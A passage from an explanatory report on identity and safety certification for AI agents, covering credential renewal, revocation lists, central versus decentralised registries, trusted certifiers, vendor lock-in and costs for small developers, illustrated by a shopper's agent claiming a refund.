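Software can renew credentials automatically, so even the 8,640 renewals a month that a five-minute credential requires would take little effort. But an agent stops working if its credential expires before the certifier can issue a new one. If credentials lasted five minutes, a ten-minute outage at the certifier would interrupt every agent it covers. If they lasted 24 hours and agents renewed them every 12, the same outage would interrupt none, because each agent's credential would still be valid for about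 12 hours when a renewal failed.

Live checks depend on the certifier even more. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. The shop may also need to check with Ana's identity provider and her bank. If all three services are equally reliable and fail independently, at least one will be down for about 130 minutes a month.

The shop then has to decide what to do when the status service is down. Refusing every request makes honest customers wait, but if the shop accepts them, an attacker with a withdrawn certificate can try to get a request accepted by knocking the service offline. The system Kroehl describes refuses requests when it can't reach the service. For small refunds, the shop could pass the request to a clerk instead.

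Live checks also let the certifier see which services people use. It would learn, for example, that Ana's agent visited a pharmacy on Monday and a debt adviser on Tuesday. Live checks of website certificates have had the same problem. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free website certificates, shut down its live status service in August 2025, mainly for privacy reasons.

A certifier can avoid most of this by publishing a signed list of withdrawn certificates every few minutes. Each shop downloads the whole list, so the certifier doesn't learn which agent the shop is checking. A list that uses one bit per certificate can cover a million certificates in 125 kilobytes. If the certifier's website goes down, the shop can use its last copy for a while.

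The maximum age of that copy should depend on what is at stake. *Provable Authority* proposes checking how recent the status information is each time someone relies on it. The shop might accept an hour-old list for a 20-dollar refund but require a live check before it sends money to a new bank account.

A single bit can't represent a partial suspension, such as when an agent loses permission to pay refunds without approval. The certifier could instead give each permission its own entry on the list, or withdraw the old credential and issue one with a narrower scope.

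### Central registries and decentralised credentials

One organisation could keep a register of all certified agents, like the FTC registry in Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act. Shops would have only one place to look, and a withdrawal would take effect everywhere at once. But an outage would affect everyone, and the operator could see who was checking whom. The operator could also remove an agent unfairly, which matters more if the operator sells agents itself.

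In a decentralised design, such as the W3C's Verifiable Credentials, the agent carries its own credentials and any shop can verify them with the issuer's public key. Verifiable Credentials also allow "selective disclosure", so Ana's agent could prove that she authorised the return without revealing her date of birth. But South and colleagues point out that OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing and cancelling permissions, while Verifiable Credentials need extra work to do this on a large scale. They expect a mixture to be most practical, with a Verifiable Credential inside an ordinary agent ID token.

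Decentralised credentials leave the shop to decide whose signature to accept. A fraudster could set up a "certifier" in an afternoon and sign credentials that pass every technical check. A genuine but careless certifier is just as much of a problem. A digital signature, for example, would not have made TRUSTe's privacy seal any more reliable.

The shop therefore needs a list of certifiers it trusts, and an accreditation body could publish one with each certifier's public key. This list would be central but short, and it would change rarely and reveal nothing about customers. The certificates could stay decentralised, with each certifier publishing its own withdrawals. This arrangement seems better than a single register of every agent.

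Commercial systems already mix the two designs. Anyone can independently verify credentials from MolTrust, which Kroehl runs, but MolTrust alone operates the registry that gives agents trust scores. DigiCert, which issues website certificates, offers agents a signed "passport" that identifies an accountable owner, and "visas" that set what the agent may access and for how long. Gibson (2026) reports in *DigiCert supports Nvidia Open Agent Safety Platform* that other companies can check a passport without using the same identity provider. Such a passport establishes only identity and permission, so the shop would still need a separate safety certificate.

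### Lock-in and small developers

An agent's identifier becomes more valuable as the agent collects certificates and builds a record of good conduct. If a platform owns the identifier, a vendor that leaves the platform may lose that record. The vendor can reduce this risk by using an identifier based on its own website address and keeping copies of the agent's credentials in an open format.

Open protocols also help. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that companies relying on a standard owned by one vendor have to accept that vendor's product decisions. The foundation had 247 member organisations in August 2026, according to Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Supporters of the A2A protocol include direct competitors. But a neutral protocol doesn't guarantee open access, because a large marketplace could use A2A and still accept credentials only from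 its own partners.

Requiring credentials can also shut out small developers and people who run their own agents. If a safety certificate costs 20,000 dollars a year, a company with a million users pays two cents per user, while a developer with 100 users pays 200 dollars per user. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests Let's Encrypt as a model, because it made website certificates free and automatic. This could work for identifiers, since software can check automatically that someone controls a website or a key. It wouldn't make safety certificates free, because someone still has to test the agent.

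Shops can limit the damage by asking for a certificate only when the stakes justify it. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people. They say agents without IDs should still have access to services, but suggest limiting how many requests those agents can make. The shop could let an uncertified agent ask where a parcel is, and have a clerk approve any refund it requests. If Ana had written her own shopping agent, she would still get her 150 dollars, perhaps a day later.
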